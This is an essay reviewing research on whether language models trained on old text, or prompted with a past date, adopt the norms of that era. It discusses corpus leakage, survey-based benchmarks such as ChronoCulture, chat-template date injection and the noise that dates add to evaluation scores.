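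Before and after using either talkie or, in the control group, GPT-5.5, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating for people of 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the control group. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group. The perceived gap between past and present therefore shrank by 0.87 points with talkie and by 0.08 with GPT-5.5, a difference of 0.79 points (95% interval 0.44 to 1.15). The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.56, usually considered medium.

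The experiment shows that talkie's opinions differed enough from present-day ones to lower participants' opinion of the past. It doesn't measure talkie's values, and the old training text is not the only possible cause of that change. The talkie group knew they were talking to a model of 1930, while the control group had no such label. A modern model told to play someone from 1930 might have had a similar effect. Many participants also asked talkie about women, race and homosexuality, where they probably expected the worst, and may have rated people of the 1920s lower for kindness and honesty because of those answers.

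The measurements came minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Participants reported little change in their own values, and the difference between the groups on that question was small and not statistically significant (*d* = 0.12).

### Text from later years

A cutoff is only as reliable as the dates attached to the documents. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that talkie correctly identifies the American president in 1936, six years after its supposed training cutoff, and that an earlier version of TimeCapsule printed "Digitized by Google". Later text can enter the training data through library stamps in scanned books and new prefaces in later editions.

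Before Kocur cleaned the corpus, the word "hitler" appeared in 331 of its about 298,000 supposedly pre-1919 documents. Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, or 2.5% of the text, by searching for such words, modern publishers' notices and late dates, running other checks, and removing duplicates. Many of the search matches were false alarms. For example, an encyclopedia's "1989" was a misread 1289, and a 1908 newspaper correctly described a loan that would run until 1968. The catalogue's date field identified none of the 13 modern scans that Kocur removed after checking where each had come from. After the cleaning, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the final corpus is probably still later text, mostly translations.

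Undated books are even harder to assign to a period. Liu first assigned each Chinese book to the dynasty named earliest in its opening lines. Under this rule, the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, counted as a mention of the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The rule also excluded nearly all text from the Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912, so the first corpus effectively ended in 1644 but contained scattered pages from the twentieth century. When given the list of Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model trained on this corpus continued with the next emperor's.

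Liu then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the date of 9,643 books from their titles, categories and first lines, and deleted suspicious paragraphs from the rest. A search for words not used in the cleaning still found at least four whole books from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

The cleaned corpus also ends gradually. Liu tested this with year-by-year histories compiled by later scholars. Compared with a modern model, Lüshi-1840 needed 38% more bits per character for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, as it should. But the rise began around the 1820s, because the court chronicles that make up most of the late material stop in 1820. TypewriterLM has a similar gap, with a cutoff of 1913 but most of its text dating from between 1800 and 1900. Its answers about votes for women will therefore draw more on the century before the suffrage campaigns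 than on their height.

These leaks are probably a smaller problem for norms than for knowledge. A model can learn a president's name from one stray page, but a norm such as deference to husbands runs through thousands of books, which a few hundred modern documents would hardly outweigh. Modern prefaces could do more harm than their number suggests, because editors are likely to use them to comment on the attitudes of the author's day. Since leakage should push a model toward present-day norms, old norms that appear despite it are more convincing, and a modern-sounding answer from a period model is harder to interpret.

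### Whose opinions survived in print

A period model learns from texts that people published at the time and libraries later kept and scanned. The TypewriterLM corpus is 97.7% books from Harvard's library. Parliamentary debates make up 0.36% of it, and court records, the closest thing to ordinary speech, make up 0.07%. In TimeCapsule's corpus, more than a third of the documents are parliamentary or legal, and masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one. Nearly four fifths of Kocur's Polish text comes from the digital library of one university in Kraków, and 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Under the borders of 1914, most of them appeared in Austria-Hungary and fewer than a quarter in the Russian Empire.

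Yakura and colleagues warn that the surviving written record favours literate and well-connected people, and that a period model extends what people wrote and preserved, which may differ from what they believed. This could be one reason why talkie matched only five of eight polls. A poll counts a farmer's wife and a judge equally, but a library holds the judge's collected opinions and is unlikely to hold her view that she should be free to take a job in town.

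Genre bias in the training text makes it harder to tell whether a model's values follow the date of that text. A model trained on nineteenth-century legal and parliamentary documents may sound stern because the documents are old or because of their genre. Comparing it with a model trained on modern web text, such as forums and product reviews, changes both the period and the genre.

### Instruction training by a modern model

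A period model needs post-training to hold a conversation, and the usual sources for that training are modern. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) quotes the team's description of how it tried to get around this. The team first trained talkie on questions and answers extracted from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. It then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred of two answers more likely, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Finally, it fine-tuned talkie on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

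The developers acknowledge that this stage "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". A smaller version wrote in listicles afterward. The stage's effect on moral opinions is harder to spot. If Claude preferred courteous answers to contemptuous ones, talkie would have become milder than its sources without learning any facts from after 1930. The etiquette manuals could have had the opposite effect, since they were written to tell readers how respectable people behave. The developers hope to eventually use their own period models as judges.

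The TypewriterLM team kept modern vocabulary out of the answers in its instruction data by limiting each one to words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The team used 1,000 such examples to train its own 1913 model to write questions, and ended up with 287,860 question-answer pairs. The data still reflects modern judgement, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and language models ranked or filtered both sets for quality. Even when asked to judge only quality, a model could favour passages whose opinions fit modern norms.

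The base versions avoid the problem, but testing them requires giving them unfinished sentences to complete instead of direct questions. Yakura and colleagues did roughly this with their twelve items.

### From one period to many

talkie's verdicts and the Polish continuations are strong evidence that a model's norms depend on its training text. No one instructed talkie to oppose interracial marriage. It is harder to show that the date of the text is responsible, because talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size, post-training and ability. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, talkie's base model scores 55.8%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third its size, scores 77.4%. Some of talkie's simple, confident verdicts may come from its limited ability.

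talkie's modern twin would remove most of these differences, and Yakura and colleagues recommend using it in a follow-up in place of GPT-5.5. Putting the same twelve sentences to both base models would take very little work. It would still compare books and newspapers with web pages. Models like the Ranke-4B family offer a way around that, since their cutoffs move from 1913 to 1946 while the kind of source can stay broadly similar. If the answer on married women's work changed between those cutoffs in step with the opinion of the time, the date would be a much better explanation than the genre.

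Even a perfect result from a period model would estimate only one of the two terms in the mixture formula, P(answer | question, e), which is how writers from era e would answer a question. It would not estimate P(e | question, date), the weight that a model trained on every era gives to era e when a prompt mentions a date such as 1930. A period model can't show whether a mention of 1930 is enough to suppress the modern writers who dominate the other model's training data, because its own training data contains none.

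Period models could test the second half on a small scale, because each covers several eras. TypewriterLM was trained on text from 1700 to 1913, and opinion on slavery changed greatly over that period. If its completions about slavery followed the opinion of 1780 after a 1780 newspaper dateline and the opinion of 1880 after an 1880 one, the dateline would have selected an era, with no modern text or modern judge to confuse the result.

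For models that have read modern text, the signs so far point to a weak effect. ProgressGym put its models through a whole further stage of training on one century's text and got only a faint trace of that century's values, which makes it doubtful that one line in a prompt would do more. The modern instruction data that came afterwards may have erased part of the effect, however. (Adding newer text to a finished model is a separate case, and a later section covers it.)

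Kocur used spelling to test whether cues about the period change what a model writes. Before 1918, much Polish print used endings such as "komisya" where modern Polish has "komisja". Kocur gave two modern Polish base models the opening of a text and counted the modern endings in what they wrote. Without any cue, the models used the modern form about 96% and 99% of the time. A heading announcing an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper, in the spelling from before the 1918 reform, barely changed these figures (97% and 98%). When Kocur instead put four real passages from the period ahead of the opening, the models used the modern form 45% and 77% of the time.

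This fits the earlier prediction that the form of an era cue matters more than the year it names. A stated date had no measurable effect, even though the heading specified which orthography to use, while about 1,700 characters of authentic prose had a considerable effect. But spelling is easier to shift than norms, because period spelling appears on almost every line and a model can pick it up from the passages it is given. Four newspaper columns may contain no opinion on whether a wife should work.

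## Asking present-day models to answer for people of an earlier year

Survey organisations have put the same questions to the same countries for decades, so a model's account of past opinion can be checked. A researcher can ask a present-day model what Canadians thought about abortion in 1999 and in 2022, then compare both guesses with the published percentages. The model is answering for other people, so the comparison measures its depicted values. It also shows how much the stated year changes the model's answers. The year should matter a lot when the task is to describe the people of 1999, so if it barely changes the description, it probably won't change the model's advice on other matters much either.

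Canadian opinion on abortion changed markedly between those two surveys, but Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted nearly the same answers for both. The example comes from *ChronoCulture*, the largest of the studies that compare a model's account of a named year with a survey from that year.

### Scoring a guess against a survey

*ChronoCulture* contains 10,360 pairs of surveys from two international programmes, the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme. Each pair is one question that pollsters asked in one country in an older and a newer year, with at least 500 respondents each time. The pairs cover 72 countries, 408 questions and the years 1985 to 2022. The researchers asked six models every question twice, changing only the year, and also asked it without a year. A prompt might state that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs,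 and ask what percentage of people in France in 2010 would choose each answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

They wanted percentages because the most common answer hides most of the change. It stayed the same in 68.2% of the pairs in which opinion shifted. In both 1996 and 2018, Bangladeshis most often rated army rule "very bad" as a way of governing their country, but the share who did so fell from 70.1% to 38.9%.

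The researchers measured such a change with the *normalised Wasserstein distance*, which is the average distance that people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one set of answers into the other, as a share of the longest possible move. One can calculate it by adding up the percentages from one end of the scale in each year and comparing the running totals.

| Answer on army rule | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Gap |
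|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps sum to 75.6 points, so the average answer moved about three quarters of a step towards "very good". The longest possible move on a four-point scale is three steps, so we divide 75.6 by three to get 25.2 points, or a distance of about 0.25. Identical answers would give 0, and everyone moving from one end of the scale to the other would give 1.

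An American question shows the opposite problem. Between 1987 and 1992, the most common view of conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs changed from "not very strong" to "strong", but the distance between the two surveys is only 0.024. Chance alone produces differences of about that size. When the researchers drew two samples of 500 people from an unchanged population, the typical distance between them was 0.016. They therefore treated pairs up to 0.03 apart as stable and called a distance of 0.20 or more a very strong shift. Only 390 pairs are in that top group, including the one from the Bangladeshi question.

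### One prediction for two years

The researchers scored the models with the same distance, after dropping the quarter of question-and-country combinations for which a model's undated guess fitted no survey year well. This keeps the results from simply reflecting a lack of knowledge about a country. For Llama-3.3-70B, the model they used for most checks, the pattern was the same without the filter.

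If a model tracks change, its guess for 1996 should be closer to the 1996 survey and its guess for 2018 closer to the 2018 survey. Where opinion had shifted, 9–15% of pairs of guesses matched the surveys in this way, depending on the model. In 80–87% of pairs, both guesses were closer to the same year's survey, and in the remaining few the guesses were swapped, each closer to the other year's survey. If naming a year only moved the guesses at random, matched and swapped pairs would be about equally common. Matched pairs were two to three times as common, so the guesses do reflect the named year to some extent.

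| Shift in opinion | Distance between surveys | Each guess closer to its own year | Median share of the change that models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.03 to 0.10 | 7–12% | 60–95% |
| Strong | 0.10 to 0.20 | 11–20% | 38–50% |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 19–30% | 26–40% |

The ranges run from the lowest to the highest of the six models. The last column leaves out pairs for which a model gave the same guess for both years, which happened in 10–33% of cases even after a very strong shift. If those pairs count as zero, the median is at most 46% for any model and any size of shift, and it stays near 30% throughout for Llama-3.3-70B. The apparent decline down the column is partly an effect of leaving out these pairs, but the underestimate remains with or without them.

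OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave identical guesses for different years less often than any other model, and its guesses for single years were the most accurate. But where people's answers had shifted very strongly, its guesses, when they differed, covered a median of only 26% of the actual change, less than the other models' guesses did.

To measure the effect of naming a year, *ChronoCulture* also prompted each model without a date, used that guess for both years, and counted how often it came within 0.10 of both surveys. The undated guess did better than the guesses for named years when opinion had shifted moderately, and slightly better when it had hardly moved. After a very strong shift, the undated guess could never succeed, because the two surveys were more than 0.20 apart. The guesses for named years came within 0.10 of both surveys in 10–20% of these pairs. This is the paper's clearest sign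 that some models can change their account of a country to fit the year.

Almost all of the improvement comes from naming the older year. When survey answers had shifted very strongly (by at least 0.20), naming the older year brought guesses closer to that year's survey by 0.03 to 0.05 on average for all six models. Naming the newer year changed the average error by less than 0.01. Across all pairs, naming a year helped 20–44% of the guesses and hurt a similar share. A gain of 0.03 is small next to a shift of at least 0.20, and the researchers interpret it more as a consistent direction than a large improvement.

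### Which changes models follow

The models did much better on some subjects than on others. On questions about the family in the International Social Survey Programme, they moved in the right direction for 94% of the pairs with a strong or very strong shift, compared with 45–52% for democracy and political engagement, social inequality, and work. On democracy, they came within 0.10 of both World Values Survey results for 71% of the pairs where opinion was stable, but for only 17% after a large shift. After large shifts, they were also about twice as accurate in Western countries (35%) as in South and Southeast Asia or in the Middle East and North Africa (16% each), although they described stable opinion in Western and Middle Eastern countries about equally well.

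A plausible reason is that people write about these changes most. Many books and articles describe how Western attitudes to marriage, sex and women's work became more liberal, and a model could learn the direction of that change from any of them without reading what people wrote in 1990. Far fewer describe how Bangladeshis came to view army rule more favorably, which also contradicts the usual story of growing support for democracy. If this is right, the models' successes come from reported history. *ChronoCulture* doesn't test this explanation.

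The models also predicted change where there was none. For 30–36% of the stable pairs, their two guesses differed by more than the 0.03 that sampling error could explain. Randomness in the output is unlikely to be the cause, since repeated runs of Llama-3.3-70B gave identical predictions 90.5% of the time. The models may sometimes have applied the familiar liberal trend to countries and questions where it doesn't hold, and some of the movement is probably date noise.

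Wording matters about as much as the year. The researchers rephrased the instruction for Llama-3.3-70B in two ways, asking it to picture a nationally representative survey or 100 adults, and its predictions moved by 0.069 and 0.060 on average. The model typically captures 30% of a real shift in opinion, so if opinion shifted by 0.20 between two years, changing the year in the prompt would move its prediction by 0.06. The main patterns held after the rewording, but a researcher who changed the year and the wording together couldn't tell which had caused a difference.

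### Countries move much more than years

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked a similar question about whole countries and tested four mostly newer models: Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Qwen3.6-Plus. They reduced ten indicators from the World Values Survey to a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard tool in values research. One axis of the map runs from traditional values, such as the importance of God and obedience in children, to secular ones. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression, which includes tolerance of homosexuality, trust in strangers and willingness to sign petitions. The sample was 40 countries surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023.

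The models estimated how a population would answer each item, ten times per question, in three conditions. The prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", named a country, or named both a country and the year of a survey. Naming the country reduced the distance between the models' answers and the country's latest surveyed position from 0.49 to 0.62 units down to 0.15 to 0.24, on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre.

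Adding the year of the latest survey changed the distance by less than 0.01 for every model. Daryani and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak test of the year, since a model given no date presumably describes a country as it is now, and the latest survey is the closest to now. But they also point out that answers to undated prompts were often a few years out of date, and that naming the recent year didn't correct them. This agrees with the finding in *ChronoCulture* that naming the newer year rarely helps.

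To test whether the models' answers reflect change over time, the researchers compared each country's path across the map with the path the answers traced when the models were given the year of each survey. Ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Thailand, had moved steadily in one direction. For these countries, the models' paths covered a median of 45% to 68% of the actual distance.

| Model | Average lag of undated answers | Latest survey fits best | Share of change captured, ten steady countries | Reversals reproduced, of six |
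|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% of countries | 56% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 58% | 68% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 58% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 45% | 1 |

Most countries in the sample moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by shifting its answers for every country in that direction. Daryani and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the order of the model's shifts. Suppose a model's answers for Mexico shift differently in 2000–2005, 2005–2012 and 2012–2018. If these shifts match Mexico's real ones better in the right order than in a shuffled order, the model has captured something about when Mexico changed. If the order makes no difference, the model has captured only the general drift.

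Qwen3.6-Plus captured the largest share of the change in the steady countries, but its steps fitted no better in the correct order than when shuffled. Gemini 3.6 Flash's steps fitted better in the correct order in every version of the test. Those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did so only in some versions, including the one restricted to the 14 countries with four surveys, where shuffling is most informative. The advantage of the correct order was small even for Gemini.

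Reversals distinguish real knowledge from drift most clearly, because the general trend gives the wrong answer. Six countries in the sample (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) had reversed direction, so the four models had 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. They turned sharply at the right survey in seven cases, and in only four of those was the movement around the turning point at least half as large as the real one. Claude Opus 4.8 reversed Zimbabwe's direction at almost exactly the right time, but its movement was 19% as large as the real one.

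Claude made three sharp turns, the most of any model, while GPT-5.5 made two that also passed the distance test. With so few cases, the difference between models means little. The overall failure rate is more informative, and is what one would expect from models that learned the trend in values better than its exceptions.

These models captured more of the change than those in *ChronoCulture*, which captured at most 40% after very strong shifts. Newer models may be better, but the map also combines several questions, which averages out errors on any one of them, and it relies heavily on religion, abortion and homosexuality, where the direction of change is well known. *ChronoCulture* includes many questions about government and inequality, on which its models did worst. The studies found that models understate change, but their estimates of how much differ partly because they covered different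 topics.

### Which year an undated answer resembles

When a prompt names no year, models' guesses lean slightly towards the present compared with chance. In *ChronoCulture*, the undated guess was closer to an earlier survey than to the newest one in 52–54% of cases, but a country with five surveys has four earlier ones, so even a random guess would usually land on one of those. For questions with exactly two surveys, where chance is 50%, Llama-3.3-70B's undated guess was closer to the newer survey 54.6% of the time. With three or more surveys, it matched the newest 36.3% of the time, against 30.9% for a random choice.

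The lags that Daryani and colleagues found need the same correction. They looked for the survey closest to each undated answer and counted how many years old it was. A model can't match a survey later than the latest one, so errors can only make the lag longer. The analysis covered the 36 countries whose values had moved measurably, of which 14 had four surveys and 22 had three. Picking a survey at random for each country would give an average lag of about 1.2 surveys and land on the latest one 30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had a lag of 0.97 surveys and landed on the latest one 36% of the time, which is not far from random. Gemini 3.6 Flash did clearly better. It had a lag of 0.67 surveys and landed on the latest one 56% of the time.

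Average distances give a fairer picture of the period the models default to. Across the 36 countries, every model's undated answers were closest on average to the latest survey and further from each older one. Claude's answers were almost as close to the previous survey (0.184 units) as to the latest (0.180), which suggests that its default does lie some years back. Gemini's gap was wider (0.186 against 0.155). The models therefore probably lag on values, as they do on facts, but likely by less than the headline figures of 4.5 to 7.0 years.

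This helps to explain an apparent disagreement with an older study. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with the last three rounds of the World Values Survey on 75 shared questions. Both models fitted the latest round best. Daryani's team found the same thing when, like Liu's team, it averaged the fit over countries. The disagreement arises mainly when researchers instead count the countries or questions for which each survey is closest.

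The two studies differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues didn't include a country or a year in this comparison, so the models' answers weren't accounts of any particular population. They also compared the rounds only for countries whose answers a model matched about as well as the average human answer across countries did, and their threshold guaranteed only five such countries. For countries that a model matched poorly, the comparison gives no evidence about which period its answers resemble.

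They suggest two reasons for the recent slant. The people who rate answers during post-training live now, and recent opinion is much easier to find online. No experiment has isolated either reason, and both could be true. The researchers also assume that a model ought to reflect contemporary opinion, which is a reasonable aim for an assistant but would make it a poor source on what people thought in 1999.

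Another part of their study is relevant to how a cue about the period might work. They tried to bring models' answers closer to a particular country's, either by telling the model in English to pretend to be from that country or by asking the question in the country's language without that instruction. The two methods worked about equally well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average fit to Chinese opinion rose from 0.812 to 0.836 with the English instruction and to 0.837 with a question in Chinese. For Germany, both methods raised it from 0.841 to 0.861.

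The equivalent for time would be a survey question written in the English of the period, modeled on Kocur's Polish passages, which shifted spelling far more than a stated year did. None of these survey studies tried this. Any year in their prompts was given in modern English, which is probably a weaker cue, and we can infer little from their results about how a page of period prose would affect the same answers.

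### Voices from before the polls

The surveys in these studies begin in 1985, and most of the changes they record are modest compared with those since 1900. None of the studies follows one country's opinion decade by decade over a longer span. The United States would be the natural country to study, since the Gallup polls that Yakura and colleagues used with talkie go back to 1936.

*Chronologic* covers an older period, 1831 to 1930, but has to use published writing instead of polls. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. Each question comes with a short description of its source. The researchers chose obscure books to reduce the chance that a model had memorised them. When they removed proper names from passages of 16 of the books and asked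 four models to fill them in, the models got none right in 240 attempts.

Some of the questions concern opinion. One asks what Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, would likely have said in his 1922 history about how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India. Basu gave the credit to Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on education. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 British government commission, which credited Macaulay. Both texts are authentic to the period, so a model can't answer correctly just by sounding old. It has to give the view of a particular kind of person, and "people in 1922" is too broad to identify that view.

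For questions like this, a language model judges the answer by comparing it, one pair at a time, with authentic period answers and several wrong ones. An authentic answer scores about 90 out of 100. On tasks that required writing a passage or a line of dialogue, GPT-4o scored 26.0, GPT-4.1 44.0, GPT-5.4 68.0, GPT-5.6 71.7 and the later GPT-6 Astra 71.4. The conversational version of talkie scored 32.9.

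Part of that score comes from the question alone. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions, so it might answer Basu's question as a very different writer. Its score for writing fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which shows that the model uses the description. But the experiment changed the date, the country and the writer's profession together, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the date.

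The same models could often spot their own failures. When the researchers put a model's poor answer next to an authentic one and asked which was better, models that reason before answering chose the authentic one 71–84% of the time. They evidently recognise a period voice better than they produce one, as one would expect if they learned about the past partly by reading descriptions of it.

*ChronoCulture* also tests GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which allows a rough comparison. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score for period writing rose from 26.0 to 68.0, while the share of shifted survey pairs in which each guess was closer to its own year rose only from 11.1% to 14.6%. The periods and tasks differ, but learning to write convincingly as someone from a past decade doesn't seem to have brought much improvement in estimating how opinion changed.

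Like the period models, *Chronologic* mostly represents educated writers, and its scores for writing depend on the judgement of one Claude model, although six human readers checked that model's rankings. It also proposes an experiment that would come much closer to measuring era selection. A researcher would take advice from a conduct book of 1910, change the date in the description, and record the probability the model assigns to each piece of advice at each date. If "a wife should defer to her husband's wishes" were likely for 1910 and unlikely for 1990, the date would be changing the norms the model expects people to write. The researchers think no model they tested is accurate enough yet to give trustworthy results.

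### What this implies for era selection

Era selection requires a date to shift a model towards the norms of people writing at that date. The survey studies favored such a shift, because the date stood next to the question, the instructions asked for the opinions of people at that time, and no developer rule prevented the assistant from reporting them. Even so, the models' answers usually fell well short of the full change in opinion, and for a large minority of questions they didn't move at all. A date line at the top of a system prompt, followed by a request unrelated to the past, is a much weaker cue.

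The same evidence counts against a strong form of reported history, since a model that described the past accurately would have done better in these tests. It fits a fixed outlook more closely, but only for time. Naming a country moved the answers by about as much as the average country's distance from the centre of the map, so the models do describe other people's values when the cue is a place. When asked about the past, they seem to apply a reduced version of the general liberalising trend of recent decades to most countries, along with other scattered shifts.

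This argument has three limits. A model that gave full weight to English text from 1996 might still miss what Bangladeshis told pollsters that year, because very few of them wrote any of that text. The prompts also ask for percentages in a structured data format, which marks them as text from the 2020s whatever year they mention, and this may keep the model from drawing on older text at all. Finally, the surveys cover only 1985 to about 2023. A model might fail to distinguish 1996 from 2018, when many of the same people were writing, and still separate 1900 from both.

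The main limitation of these experiments is that none of them asked the models for their own views. A model can describe Canadians of 1999 and 2022 identically whether its own view of abortion stays the same under every date or changes with the date for reasons unrelated to Canadians. The mapping studies show how little one can infer about a model's values from its descriptions of other people. Of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested, three placed countries too far towards self-expression and three placed them too far towards tradition. If the models' own values had influenced these descriptions, one would have to explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude made the same countries look both more tolerant and more traditional than they are.

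A poor description of 1950 also wouldn't show how the model behaves as an adviser. The model might know little about what wives in Lyon believed and still defer more to husbands when the prompt carries an old date, because old dates in its training text often come with stern, formal prose. This shift in disposition would not be era selection in the strict sense, since the advice would follow a caricature instead of the period's norms, but the woman with the job offer would still get worse advice.

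## Changing only the date in the prompt

The survey studies asked models about other people. To test a model's own answers, researchers change only the date line above the question. Several teams have done this since 2023, mostly with questions whose answers don't depend on the date, such as arithmetic problems, because they wanted to know whether the date affects test scores. Their results show how much a model's answers change with the date when norms can't be the reason. Any effect of old norms on moral answers would have to be distinguishable from that variation.

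### How the date gets into the prompt

In open models, the date comes from the *chat template*, the code that formats each message. Zahran and colleagues read the templates of six open models. Five take the date from the computer's clock each time they format a request, while Llama 3.1's uses 26 July 2024 unless the surrounding software supplies another date. All six also print a fixed knowledge cutoff just before the date. Llama 3.2's template, for example, gives December 2023 as the cutoff and today's date on the next line. IBM's Granite and Mistral's model carry the date in a default system message, so a developer who writes a system prompt removes the date, perhaps without knowing it was there.

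Companies can also add the date on their own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right answer, 15 August 2025. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, he got the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw something similar with Qwen3, whose template inserts no date. They used the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting models, with an empty system prompt and no internet access. The model still gave the correct date, 10 July 2026, which means the provider had added it.

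An experiment that changes the date in the prompt can fail if the provider has also inserted a date. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026), describes one informal trial in which a developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models used that date. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, the date OpenAI had inserted, and its output said that the system message outranked the developer's instruction. If a researcher tells such a model that it is 1950 and its answers don't change, the model may have used the inserted date instead.

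Few researchers record what date their prompts contained. Zahran and colleagues found that none of eleven widely used software packages for testing models fixes the date by default. They also read 16 conference papers whose experiments used models with a prompt template that reads the date from the system clock. None of the papers gives the date, though thirteen name the type of graphics processor.

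### How much an irrelevant date changes

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 120 billion parameters. They first checked that no question depended on the date. They then asked each model the same questions once for every day of 2024, changing only the date in the system prompt. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst day, in percentage points.

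| Task | Average over nine models | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (three exams) | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| School-level mathematics problems | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| Short programming tasks | 4.8 | 7.3 |

These figures compare the best and worst days of a whole year, so they overstate the effect of an ordinary change of date. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, those days were 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation across the year was about half a point. The largest multiple-choice gap was 12 questions out of 198. Changing the wording of the system prompt produced about as much variation as changing the date, and changing the batch size (the number of questions processed at once) produced slightly less.

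The dates on which models scored well or badly followed no pattern. For each of the 27 pairings of a model with a multiple-choice exam, the researchers measured the correlation between date and accuracy, where 0 means no trend over the year. The median was 0.02. They also checked whether dates that helped a model on one exam helped it on the others, or helped other models on the same exam. In both comparisons, the two scores moved in the same direction on 51% of dates, against 50% expected by chance. A one-year sweep can't test for era selection, since norms hardly change in twelve months, but it shows date noise clearly.

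The noise mostly affected questions on which the model was unsure. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to the answers that stayed the same on every date, and 42% to the answers that changed. Many questions worth asking in a test of values are contested, and a model may be close to evenly split on them. Its answers to those questions could flip with the date even if it had learned nothing about how norms change.

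Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy also varied more with the date when it reasoned step by step before answering, because an early change in wording led to different reasoning and sometimes a different answer. Requests for advice are the best way to measure a disposition, but they call for long replies, so we should expect the date to add more noise to them than to one-word verdicts.

Zahran and colleagues gave six open models 96 questions from each of four tests under nine dates between 2024 and 2026, and counted how many individual answers changed. The models always chose the most likely next token, so repeating a question with the same date gave identical output. For the median combination of model and test, 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong from one date to another. The overall score is less informative, since it moved by only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out.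 Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about the same as changing the batch size (4.2%).

In one of the switched answers that the researchers print, Llama-3.2-3B was asked which numbers solve x² + 1 = 0 in a system of arithmetic where 2 counts as 0. When the date was 12 February 2025, it correctly answered x = 1. When the date was 10 February, it calculated that 1² + 1 = 2 but did not treat 2 as 0, and reported no solution. What people believed in early February 2025 cannot explain this difference, but a researcher who got opposite verdicts on a moral question for the same two dates might be tempted to explain them that way.

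### The December claim

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving short or incomplete answers. One popular explanation was that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. The idea resembles era selection, except that the month would affect the model's work habits instead of the year affecting its moral norms.

In December 2023, the data scientist Rob Lynch tested whether the date in the system prompt changes the length of replies from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. He requested the same piece of machine-learning code 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. The replies averaged 4,298 characters in May and 4,086 in December, a difference of about 5%, and a *t*-test gave a p-value below 0.00000023. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reported the result and noted that the hypothesis had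 critics, including the researcher Ian Arawjo, who could not reproduce the difference with statistical significance.

A failed replication is not strong evidence against Lynch's result. His figures imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which would take around 140 replies per month to detect reliably, so a smaller replication could easily miss it.

The bigger problem is that Lynch compared only two prompts. The tiny p-value shows that the difference between them was probably not an accident of sampling, but not that December's reputation caused it, because any two dates may give different results. Zahran and colleagues found that models' answers to a single question under two recent dates differed in length by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Such differences partly cancel over many questions, but Lynch used only one task. Thousands more replies to the same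 two prompts would have made his p-value smaller without helping to identify the cause.

A better test would cover every month and write the date in several ways. *Profanity Patterns* (Schultz, 2024), a post for the AI security company SplxAI, came closer with GPT-3.5. Schultz asked the model to type a swear word eight times, a request it refused about half the time, and repeated this 100 times for each date in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Within one week in July, the model's daily compliance rate ranged from about 30% to 90%, far more than chance would produce with 100 attempts a day. It swore readily in January and March and hardly at all in October.

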